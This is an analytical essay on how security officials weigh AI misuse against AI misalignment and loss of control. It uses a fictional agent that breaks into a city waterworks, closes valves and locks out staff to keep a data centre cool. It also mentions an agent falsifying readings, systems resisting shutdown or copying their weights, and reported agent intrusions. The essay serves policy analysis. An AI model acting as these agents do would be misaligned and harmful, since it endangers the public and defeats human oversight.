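# The malicious human and the misaligned AI system as villains in official thinking about AI catastrophe

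## Two stories about who causes an AI catastrophe

People who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe tend to focus on one of two causes. Some fear that a terrorist, a criminal or a hostile government could use an AI system as a weapon. Others fear that the system itself could act against the intentions of the company that built it and cause harm that nobody wanted. Governments have heard both warnings. According to one account, officials took the threat from malicious humans more seriously because their work had taught them to look for human enemies.

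A fictional event with two possible histories shows how the stories differ. An AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction, breaks into the control system of a city's waterworks. It shuts the valves that feed the northern half of the city and locks the plant's staff out of their control screens. By the second day, the hospitals in the north depend on water tankers.

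In the terrorist version, a group that wants to frighten the city obtains a capable AI agent and removes its safeguards. The group picks the target and gives the order, and the agent carries it out.

In the data-centre version, a company outside the city has asked the same agent to keep its computers from overheating during a hot week. The cooling plant needs water, and the mains pressure is falling. The agent works out that closing valves in the north would restore the pressure, finds a way into the waterworks and closes them. It locks the staff out because they keep reopening the valves. Nobody at the company asked for any of this or would have agreed to it.

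The terrorist version more closely resembles real events. In July 2026 attackers hit water systems in at least 12 US states, and the US government tentatively attributed the attacks to Iran, according to the New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH’s water suppliers* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that in January attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to find the monitoring interfaces of a Mexican water utility, but failed to get into its operational controls. The article mainly covers tests by the security firm Frenos, in which three leading commercial models produced workable plans for attacking water and power systems in about nine out of ten attempts. Frenos stressed that its simulations did not show a model choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. The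 data-centre version now has some basis in fact too, since AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 without any human ordering it.

An official responding to the terrorist version would put attribution, or establishing who or what carried out the attack, before nearly everything else. She needs it to know whom to arrest or sanction and whether the same people plan to attack another city. Then she would ask how the group got the agent, who else could get it, and what would keep it out of their hands.

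In the data-centre version, the logs lead to the company's account within hours, but this attribution is nearly useless because no arrest would prevent a repeat. She needs to know exactly what the company asked for, whether another copy of the model with a similar job would do the same thing, how many copies are at work tonight, whether this one is still running, and whether anyone can stop it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert assessment for governments, lists features of an AI system's surroundings that would bear on her remaining questions and that don't concern anyone's motives: how critical the systems it touches are, what access it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do.

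### Villains, adversaries and accidents

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers did not intend. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives its national security readers a practical way to tell a misaligned system from a merely weak one (CNAS 2026). Greater capability improves a weak system's results but may make a misaligned system's results worse. A more capable data-centre agent, for example, might have kept the staff from noticing the closed valves at all.

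A villain is the character held responsible for the harm in a threat story. In security work, an adversary is an agent that adapts its behaviour to defeat defences, whether or not it feels malice. The data-centre agent becomes an adversary of the waterworks staff once it locks them out for reopening the valves. Whether it is also the villain depends on who tells the story, much more so than in the terrorist version. A prosecutor might blame the company that gave the agent so much freedom, and an engineer might blame whoever connected the waterworks to the internet.

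Specialists also disagree about whether to treat a misaligned AI as a villain. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, contrasts "misuse risks" with "accident risks", and counts a takeover by a power-seeking, misaligned AI as an accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, calls the same kind of system an adversary. It divides the ways advanced AI could do severe harm into four areas, illustrated here with the waterworks example.

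| Risk area | Definition | Main driver | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A terrorist group orders the shutdown |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | The agent takes the city's water to finish its cooling job |
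| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | An agent running the pumps lacks the news that a main needs repair, and bursts it |
| Structural risks | Harm comes from many people, organisations and systems interacting, with no single one at fault | Incentives, culture and the like | Utilities cut staff to match their rivals until nobody can run a plant by hand |

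Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the remedies differ. To counter misuse, they want to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities by vetting users and guarding the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. To counter misalignment, they want better training and, if that fails, monitoring and limits on what the system can reach. They add that the areas overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious human to help it copy its weights out of the company.

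The word "adversary" suggests more malice than the definition requires. Under the definition, a system "knowingly" causes harm when the reason for the harm lies in the system or its training, and its designers would not endorse that reason. A loan-scoring model that turns down applicants from minority groups because of a bias inside the model therefore counts as misaligned, though few people would call it a villain. If the reason lies in surroundings about which the system had no information, the harm is a mistake. One detail could therefore change how the data-centre agent is classified. Had it closed valves that its maps marked as disused, it would have made a mistake. Once it locks out the people who keep reopening them, the harm is hard to call a mistake. But an official in the first hours of the emergency may not know whether she is dealing with misalignment or a mistake.

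Shah and colleagues then set mistakes and structural risks aside. They expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most mistakes, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. Their reasons concern remedies rather than storytelling, but a leading laboratory's technical plan still ends up covering only the two risk areas that have an adversary. Any focus on adversaries among officials is therefore not unique to them.

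Other schemes separate the culprits less sharply. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility (humans, AI systems, or a diffuse set of interactions) and warn that many real cases will mix these causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses a single category for AI with dangerous capabilities, whether the harm comes from malicious humans, misaligned systems or plain failure. Researchers who measure official attention by counting mentions of "dangerous capabilities" therefore can't tell from the count alone which villain a government had in mind. Some analysts would drop the division between misuse and misalignment.

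### Loss of control, with and without a culprit

The worry that machines might escape human control dates from the early days of computing, when Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced it. By Bengio and colleagues' definition, loss of control has happened once nobody controls what at least one general-purpose AI system does, and people could win that control back only at extreme cost or not at all.

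That is a high bar. The data-centre agent does not reach it if engineers cut its connection on the third day and turn the valves by hand. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely but is not the same thing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that sufficient safeguards might keep even an unaligned system under control.

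A human villain could also cause loss of control deliberately, without any accident of training. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described how a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might tell it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, leaving no human in charge. That person might want to do harm, or might believe that humanity ought to make way for superior machines.

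Bengio also separated active from passive loss of control. In active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. People may have designed or instructed them to do so, or the behaviour may be unintended. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition encourages this delegation, since a firm or government that delegates less may fall behind. The field had no standard terms for these distinctions in 2025, and researchers had focused mostly on active, unintended loss.

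Passive loss has no villain, because nobody attacks anything and every system does its job. At the waterworks it might take ten years. The utility hands dosing, pumping and repairs to AI systems that do the work better than people did. The engineers who could run the plant by hand retire, and eventually the city council finds that it cannot change how the water runs because nobody understands the process any more. Ordinary automation already creates a small degree of this dependence. The treatment plant in Concord, New Hampshire, runs with less than half the staff it would need offline, its superintendent told the New Hampshire Bulletin.

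A story whose villain is a misaligned machine therefore covers only the active, unintended part of loss of control. Much of the specialist literature is also limited to that part. Bengio and colleagues confine their section on loss of control to active scenarios, Uuk and colleagues exclude passive loss, and Shah and colleagues classify gradual loss of control as a structural risk. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists "gradual human displacement in decision making" and "loss of control to rogue superintelligence" as separate dangers.

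### The claim in four steps

The idea that villains steer official attention is really a chain of separate assertions:

1. Officials judge new threats with models that their predecessors built around human enemies.
2. Misuse fits those models.
3. Misalignment does not fit them.
4. The poor fit reduced the attention that officials gave to loss of control.

Someone could accept the first two and reject the rest. The third is weaker than it looks, because how well the machine fits depends on which kind of human adversary it is compared with. A misaligned agent is not much like a terrorist but is passably like a disloyal employee, and Shah and colleagues propose defending against it much as a company defends against an untrusted insider. The chapter on threats in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is organised around intent and capability and has a heading for AI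 as a threat actor, so at least some people who write for policymakers have fitted the machine into the old scheme.

The fourth step asserts both that there was an attention gap and that the poor fit caused it. Policymakers certainly paid some attention to loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the subject was drawing increased attention from policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic. Their employer, Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, points to a Californian statute, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which mention loss of control. Any gap must then be relative. It could mean that loss of control received less attention than misuse, or less than the danger deserved. Showing the first requires some kind of count. Showing the second requires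 a view on how dangerous loss of control is, and experts differ widely on that.

The state of the evidence alone might explain a gap in official attention to the two risks. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies that tested systems available up to mid-2025 for eight properties relevant to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence had serious limits and much of it came from artificial settings, not that the probability was low. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. An official could have read that and gone back to bioterrorism without any prejudice about culprits. The two explanations are hard to separate, though, because Uuk and colleagues also warn that risks with simpler causal structures can look better supported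 when the underlying danger is comparable, and a terrorist with a weapon is a very simple causal structure.

Vagueness could have had the same effect, since officials may neglect a danger that nobody has defined for them, whether the villain is a human or an AI system. Apollo Research complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of what "loss of control" means, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise finds significant gaps in how policymakers and the AI industry understand it.

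The villain explanation is still useful if it predicts something that these rivals do not. Governments plan for floods, so the lack of an enemy cannot by itself explain why officials neglect a risk. A defender of the explanation has to argue that the misaligned agent gets less attention because it behaves like an enemy without having an enemy's motives, and so falls to neither the people who plan for attacks nor the people who plan for accidents. If that is right, officials should have paid more attention to passive loss of control than to the rogue machine, because no one could mistake passive loss of control for an attack. If officials instead respond to enemies of any sort, they should have paid passive loss of control less attention.

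## What security officials look for in a threat, and how each story fits

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put the habit of looking for an enemy into a short formula. He was writing about the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and he wanted to explain why each government found the other so alarming. His answer, in *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, was:

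perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

On this account, a neighbour with a large army and no wish to use it poses no threat, and neither does a group that wants to destroy a city but has no weapons. Officials have to estimate both capability and intent, so the formula describes what alarms them, which may differ from the actual danger.

### Capability times intent

Invented numbers show the effect of multiplying capability by intent, with each scored from 0 to 1. A small terrorist group with no laboratory might get 0.2 for capability and 1.0 for intent, so its threat score is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. A highly capable AI system might get 0.9 for capability, but an official who believes that machines cannot want anything will give it 0 for intent, so its threat score is 0.9 × 0 = 0.

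The AI system's zero for intent also keeps its score at zero however capable it becomes, while each extra 0.1 of capability adds 0.1 to the terrorist group's score. An official who reasons this way could read a year of increasingly alarming test results without becoming more worried, because the tests measure capability and not intent.

Cold War planners often avoided giving an adversary a zero for intent. They had little direct knowledge of what Soviet leaders wanted, so they looked at the Soviet arsenal and assumed the worst. An official who treated AI systems this way would give a very capable one a high score for intent too. To give it a zero, the official would have to add to ordinary security thinking the belief that a machine has no intentions to estimate.

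Officials have no settled way to estimate intent in humans either. In 2011 the press of the US Air Force's Air University published *From the Mind to the Feet*, a collection of essays on the subject for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. According to its foreword, there was near-universal agreement that intent is essential, but no coherent body of research on it.

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether a threat requires hostile intent. Miguel (2013), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, explains that for classical realists a threat grows with the gap in power between two states, whatever the stronger one wants. Stephen Walt's 1987 theory considers a state's total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive it seems. Each contributes to the threat, so a state with peaceful intentions can still frighten its neighbours. Both theories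 are about states, but a reader who applied either to a very capable AI system would find some threat even without hostile intent.

John Cobb went further in *A Study of International Threat*, his 1964 master's thesis at Michigan State University. He borrowed from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and defined a threat as anything that tends to push a system away from its preferred state. A fever threatens a mammal, for example, and falling income threatens a business. The preferred state of the waterworks is normal pressure in the northern mains, so by Cobb's definition the terrorist group and the data-centre agent threaten it equally.

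Advice to policymakers still tends to start with the actor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing booklet from May 2026, treats risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, and defines threat as "who acts and why". Its examples of actors range from governments to terrorist groups. The booklet does not tell readers to multiply the three factors, but an official who did so and scored threat as zero would get a total risk of zero, even if she knew that the waterworks had weak passwords and that hospitals depended on it. As a partial remedy, the booklet suggests that policymakers ask anyone who proposes a policy which actor they have in mind, and it includes autonomous AI systems among the possible answers.

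### Replacing intent with a probability

An official can avoid arguing about machine minds by changing the second factor from what the system intends to how likely it is to take a harmful course of action. Emergency planners estimate the chance of a flood in much the same way. The table compares the two methods, again with invented numbers.

| Case | Capability | Intent | Singer's score | Probability of harmful action | Revised score |
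|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| AI system that rarely acts harmfully | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| AI system that does so more often | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The terrorist group's score halves because a group that wants to attack may quarrel, lose its nerve or run out of money before it tries. Whether the AI system ranks above or below the group now depends on the probability, and their scores are equal when it is about 0.11. Evidence could change that probability, and therefore the ranking, but the revised method doesn't show that AI systems are more dangerous than terrorists.

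It also lets an official account for copies. There is only one terrorist group, but a company may sell the same agent to hundreds of customers. If each of 500 copies has a one in a thousand chance of doing serious harm in a year, and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 0.39. The revised score is then about 0.35. In reality, copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures would tend to cluster. For the same average failure rate, clustering raises the chance of a year with no failures and of a year with many at once.

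The probability is hard to estimate. For a terrorist group, analysts use informants, intercepted messages and the record of past attacks. For an AI system, engineers can run the same system through the same situation thousands of times, which police cannot do with a suspect. But a system may behave differently in a test than in a real waterworks. The two factors may also rise together. A less capable agent could not have found its way to the valves, so it would never have had the chance to close them.

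Leaders do sometimes fear things that have no intentions. Oren (2025), in *Threat Perception in International Relations*, notes that scholars have for decades portrayed leaders as weighing adversaries' capabilities and intentions, and argues that this leaves out how danger feels to the leaders. One of his cases is Naoto Kan, Japan's prime minister during the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, who considered evacuating the whole Tokyo metropolitan area. Kan had supported nuclear power and later wrote that the accident changed his mind. Singer's formula would have given the reactors a threat score of zero because they had no intentions. However, Kan was responding to an emergency already under way, so the case shows less about how leaders treat a machine that has not yet hurt anyone.

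### What the security models need from a threat

Officials also have working routines, each of which requires a threat to have particular features. In an invented example of misuse, three people with little scientific training decide to release a pathogen in a crowded city and use an AI model to make up for the expertise they lack.

Counterterrorism officers would first try to identify the plotters, perhaps through a worried relative or a supplier who reports an odd order. They would then watch the plotters to learn who else was involved, and disrupt the plot by arresting them or seizing their materials. If the officers came too late, investigators would establish who was responsible for the attack and the courts would punish them. This routine depends on the plotters remaining the same people throughout, so that what officers learn by watching them can later help prosecutors.

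The data-centre agent fits some of these steps well. The company can watch it more closely than any police force could watch a suspect, because it can record every command the agent issues. The company can also disrupt the agent's work by cancelling its passwords, if it notices in time. Identification is harder, because before the hot week there is no plot to discover, only a tendency that every copy of the agent may share and that nothing has yet triggered. Attribution, which players in a crisis exercise have had to attempt with an AI attacker, is quick here but isn't very useful. Punishment hardly applies. A court can fine the company and the developer can retrain the model, but retraining is more like a product recall than a prison sentence.

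Nonproliferation officials look for an input that a weapon cannot do without and that few people can supply. For nuclear weapons, this is uranium or plutonium of a suitable grade. They then persuade suppliers to check their customers, send inspectors to account for the material, and impose sanctions on governments that cheat. Counterterrorism pursues people who already intend harm, while nonproliferation tries to limit the capability of anyone who might. Because nonproliferation works on capability, the first of Singer's two factors, it might seem well suited to a machine whose intent nobody can estimate.

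Nonproliferation aims to keep dangerous things from those who would misuse them. In the data-centre story, a lawful company bought a legal product for a harmless purpose, so even a perfect nonproliferation system would have approved the sale.

Of the ways to counter a threat, deterrence depends most on the target. According to a volume on twenty-first-century deterrence from Air University, the small number of nuclear-armed states shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, and the word came to mean nuclear deterrence. *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* (Sin, 2024) traces the literature on deterring terrorists to the September 11 attacks.

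To deter someone, a government has to threaten a punishment that the target wants to avoid and believes will follow. Jervis (1982) pointed out in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence can fail if the two sides disagree about how bad the punishment would be or how likely it is. His example is Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, which is where he wants to go. The target must also be able to hold back and expect that doing so will spare it the punishment.

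Even when the target is human, governments do much of this by guesswork. HCSS's *Dancing in the Dark* (2023), a Dutch study of deterrence, compares policymakers to dancers who know their own moves but can only guess at their partners' intentions. The three plotters would be hard to deter if they expected to die in the attack. The company that runs the data centre would be much easier to deter because it could lose money, its reputation and perhaps a licence.

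It is unclear whether anyone could deter the agent itself. Its operators might warn it that they will switch it off if it touches the valves. A system that plans ahead might then leave the valves alone, since it cannot cool the computers once it is off. Or it might close them and falsify the pressure readings. Unlike anyone who tried to deter Moscow, the operators could at least test the warning many times in a simulated waterworks to see which response was more common.

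### The two stories under the same questions

The table puts the questions behind these routines to the bioterrorism plot and the data-centre agent.

| Question | Bioterrorism plot (misuse) | Data-centre agent (misalignment) |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | Three people with names, addresses and friends | A model working under a company's account, with copies elsewhere |
| Motive? | To kill many people | To keep the computers cool, as far as anyone can tell |
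| Means? | A pathogen, laboratory equipment and technical help from an AI model | An internet connection, the company's passwords and skill at breaking into networks |
| Scarce input? | Biological materials, practical skill and perhaps access to a capable model | Advanced chips, which its operator holds lawfully |
| Warning signs? | Odd purchases, messages, and requests that an AI model refuses | Actions nobody asked for, in tests or in the logs, and attempts to gain wider access |
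| Deterrence? | Weak against people who expect to die, stronger against suppliers | Uncertain against the agent, stronger against the company |
| Responsible agency? | Police and intelligence services, with public health agencies | The company at first, then perhaps a cybersecurity agency, a water regulator or a body that tests AI |

The agent's means and warning signs are fairly easy to describe, and officials who deal with insider risk, the danger from people with authorised access, would recognise much of its column. The motive and agency rows are harder to fill in. The agent's motive explains what it did but would interest nobody beforehand, since every data centre needs to keep its computers cool. Several agencies could claim the case, but none would regard it as its main job. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and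 Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, a leading part in overseeing the most capable systems, including access controls and incident reporting.

Governments can address a danger even when there is no enemy behind it. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, scientific organisations and the press, and found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. Threat language identifies a clear antagonist and calls for urgent, exceptional measures. Risk language describes diffuse dangers, often with no defined antagonist, and calls for steady management.

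Whether a text used the language of threat or of risk seemed to depend on who wrote it. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 10.67% of the coded passages concerned militarisation and 3.34% regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. This suggests that officials might leave a misaligned system to regulators rather than ignore it, although regulators' language is less urgent. The evidence is thin because the sample was small, the researchers chose the texts themselves, and they counted vocabulary, which may not reveal much about where a government sends its money and staff. They also found that the threat-based documents came mostly from the first Trump administration and the risk-based ones from the Biden administration, so politics may explain part of the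 contrast.

### Where misuse fits badly too

The misuse column makes the fit look neater than it is. Inspectors can detect the theft of enriched uranium because the material is missing, but someone who steals a model's weights leaves the originals in place and can distribute copies at almost no cost. If a developer publishes the weights, officials no longer have a supplier to control. Plotters who run a model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and officials lose one of the warning signs in the table because no company sees what the plotters ask it.

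The phrase "malicious actor" covers both states and small groups, which call for different treatment. A hostile state may train its own models and run its own laboratories, so foreign suppliers can at most delay it by refusing to sell. Deterrence suits it better, because a rival can threaten its cities, leaders and economy. A small group has little to threaten but depends on other people for almost everything it needs, so denial is the better approach. A state's intent is also harder to score, because a government can trade with a rival, spy on it and prepare for war with it in the same year.

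Even so, Singer's formula favours the misuse story in one respect. The Federation of American Scientists, discussing cyberattacks, says AI pairs existing malicious intent with greater capability. If help from an AI model raises the terrorist group's capability from 0.2 to 0.4, the group's threat score doubles. A laboratory's finding that its new model is unusually good at biology therefore gives officials a reason to worry more about terrorists, but leaves the model's own score at zero.

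### A Cold War strategy with AI on the list of threats

Some people who apply Cold War thinking to AI also treat the AI system itself as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) openly transfers nuclear-age policy to AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, and reject comparisons with electricity and the printing press because they think these miss the danger to national security. They list three threats: rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems, and one caption reads "States, terrorists, and AIs are threats to national security."

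That counts against any strong version of the villain explanation. But the paper comes from people who had studied AI before they turned to strategy, so it cannot show what an official with a career in counterterrorism would have done. Including misaligned AI in a list of threats also does not determine how the remedies will deal with it.

Their first remedy is deterrence. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position, which is similar to the mutual assured destruction that once existed between the United States and the Soviet Union. The arrangement is also meant to cover loss of control, because a state that lost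 control of its AI in a hurried race would endanger every other state.

In this scheme, the threat is meant to deter a government, not the AI system. The possibility of a hostile AI system becomes a reason to restrain a human enemy. That might work for a large project that a rival's spies can find. It wouldn't have helped at the waterworks, where the agent was an ordinary product and no government was in a race.

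The second remedy is nonproliferation, aimed at "rogue actors", by which the authors mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare AI chips to uranium and propose three kinds of control, each with a precedent in the control of weapons:

- Compute security means knowing where the most advanced chips are and stopping smugglers, as governments do with nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.
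- Information security means protecting model weights from theft.
- AI security means that companies detect and block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order can screen for known pathogens.

The strategy covers loss of control under AI security, alongside malicious use, and some of the tools serve both purposes. Strong protection for the weights could stop a thief from taking them and a misaligned system from sending itself elsewhere. A record of where the chips are could help investigators find the machines running an escaped copy. Screening requests is less useful, because a misaligned system could do harm while carrying out a request like "keep the computers cool", which would pass any filter. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much of the control problem as open-ended. Researchers can work on making present systems follow instructions, but steering a population of fast-changing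 AI systems is a problem with no clear boundaries and no agreed test of success.

The best-known case against this approach appeared a month later in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they object to treating it as a separate species. They would therefore question whether it belongs on a list of enemies. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

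Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that nonproliferation can work. Knowledge of how to build capable models has already spread widely, the cost of building a model of a given capability keeps falling, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. Governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions effective. The restrictions would also create new dangers. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many services come to depend on the same systems and share their weaknesses, and a society that has relied on keeping the models scarce is badly prepared when one leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences closer to the harm, such as controls on dangerous biological materials and equipment, which work whether or not the plotters had help from an AI model.

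*Superintelligence Strategy* came out too early to answer this, but it already allows for one of the objections, that rich states can afford to build their own models. It leaves the great powers to deter one another and tries to deny AI only to terrorists and small pariah states. Falling costs are a more serious problem for the strategy, because in time they would bring capable models within reach of those groups too. The Federation of American Scientists takes a position between the two. It considers controls built around separate technologies and actors a poor match for AI, whose risks emerge from the interaction of capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. But it still wants safeguards on access to high-risk capabilities, so that defenders have time to adapt. On that view, a barrier that lasts two years can be worth having if someone uses the time to screen DNA orders and repair old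 software.

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its confidence partly on how slowly cautious industries adopt complex AI. The medical software company Epic, for example, made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a clue that comes too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such failures, together with regulation, keep adoption slow wherever mistakes can have serious consequences. This is a good reason to expect that few waterworks will soon let an AI agent control their valves. It is less reassuring in the data-centre story, where the agent was working for someone else and broke into a waterworks that had not adopted AI.

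Resilience, the policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer, does help there. Valves that staff can turn by hand and reserve tanks at the hospitals would protect the northern half of the city from both the terrorists and the AI agent, and the utility could install them without deciding which it feared more. It is less clear how much such measures would help against a much more capable system acting in many cities at once. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they think is the median outcome, and they acknowledge that they cannot be certain of it.

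## Novel, humanlike or fictional: three objections to the machine as enemy

An official who hears the data-centre story might object that nothing like it has happened before and that no agency exists to deal with it. She might also object that it attributes a mind to software, or that it sounds like a film. People often combine these objections into a general sense that the machine is not a serious enemy, but they need different answers, and some have no bearing on whether the warning is true.

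### No precedent and no category

The objection about novelty combines a point about evidence, which has some force, with one about administration. Officials estimate the chance of a terrorist attack partly from past attacks, and until recently nobody had a comparable record for AI agents that act against their developers' intentions. Without a record, officials should be very unsure of the probability, but that is no reason to put it near zero. Suppose 100 companies had each run a capable agent for a year without a serious incident. If the true risk were 3% per company per year, the chance of such a clean record would still be about 5% (0.97^100). There is now also a precedent, the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

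The division of work between ministries does not affect what an agent does to a valve, but it could explain why officials neglect the threat from machines. Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and later moved to an advocacy group, the AI Policy Network, came close to saying so in June 2025. According to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he told members that the United States was in two races with China. One was for commercial and military advantage, which he called "the ancient game of great power politics played with new pieces". The other was towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which humans might lose control of. He said the second race probably got less attention because it was harder to grasp. He made the remark in passing and offered no evidence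 for it.

The lack of a category also causes practical problems. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California with a degree in computer science, described one case in *AI is already too powerful*, an opinion article of 14 August 2026 (Lieu 2026). The US government worried that two of Anthropic's models had guardrails too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents. By his account, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June that led to the models going offline. He objected that Washington had to improvise with a trade tool and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Export controls belong to nonproliferation, so officials seem to have used the closest existing tool for a new problem. But weak guardrails are at least as much a problem of misuse as of misalignment, so the lack of a suitable tool was not limited to cases where the machine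 is the villain.

People who want to answer the novelty objection usually borrow a category from product safety. Lieu points to recalls of dangerous cars and contaminated food. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI, uses bridges, medicines and aircraft. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she argues that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, that those industries have to meet strict safety standards, and that AI should too. The novelty objection applies to the first premise, because a bridge may collapse during an inspection but does not keep its inspectors out. Officials can therefore take a procedure, and an office to run it, from product safety, but they may have to look elsewhere for methods that work on something that adapts.

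Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to restrict or shut down dangerous models. The bill creates a new category, the "loss-of-control scenario", in which an AI model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to a news report on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's page *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. This threshold is far lower than the one Bengio and colleagues set. The data-centre agent would meet the bill's definition when it closed the first valve. A law meant for emergencies probably needs a low threshold, but the bill now applies "loss of control" to a single bad action, while the scientific literature uses the term for a near-permanent condition.

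### A story that gives the machine a mind

The second objection is that people who talk about what an AI system "wants" project human psychology onto software. Doubts about whether machines have feelings would count against the warning if it depended on their having them.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett explained why it need not, most fully in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics, as an engineer does when calculating the pressure at which a pipe will burst. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, which is how anyone can predict, without opening an alarm clock, that it will ring at seven. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what goals and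 beliefs it should have given its situation, and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Its opponent cannot trace the electrical activity in its circuits, but she can often guess its next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

The data-centre agent shows why the choice of stance matters. Nobody could predict its behaviour from the physics of its chips or the billions of numbers in its model. From the design stance, an engineer would expect a cooling controller to run pumps and fans and to raise an alarm when water ran short, but not to break into a waterworks. From the intentional stance, she would attribute to the agent the goal of keeping the computers cool and the belief that closing valves in the north would raise the pressure. She could then predict that it would close them if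 it could and try to stop anyone who reopened them.

She could also predict that the agent would have no reason to keep the valves shut if tankers brought the cooling plant enough water. A terrorist group that wanted to frighten the city would keep them shut anyway. Knowing this difference would be useful on the second day of the emergency, when hospitals were running out of water.

None of these predictions requires malice, a wish to harm someone. The agent's goal does not include the people in the north, and their lack of water is a side effect. The predictions do not require consciousness either, since the valves close at the same moment whether or not the agent has experiences. An official applying Singer's formula can use the stance to estimate the intent term without a theory of machine minds.

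Lieu illustrated the point about malice with an example about his son. If he gives his son $4 for milk that now costs $5, the boy comes home without milk rather than robbing a bank for the extra dollar. Lieu wrote that an AI agent fixed on its goal has no such common sense. He said the model in the Hugging Face break-in "was just trying to finish its homework", and that this should frighten readers more. One reason to agree is that ordinary tasks are far more common than malicious ones, so a danger that can arise from ordinary tasks has many more chances to occur.

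There is a serious case against attributing goals to machines. Once the valves are closed, anyone can find a goal that makes closing them look sensible, even if the cause was a simple malfunction. Dennett recognised this problem himself, joking that a lectern could pass for a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. That description fits everything the lectern does, but it predicts nothing that we couldn't already predict from the lectern's weight.

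The word "goal" also suggests other human traits. A person who wants something badly today will probably want it tomorrow, fears death and may hold a grudge. An AI model may act as though it had a goal under one set of instructions and show no sign of it when somebody rewords them. An official who imagines a determined enemy might spend the first day trying to negotiate with the agent or frighten it, instead of having an engineer change a line in its instructions.

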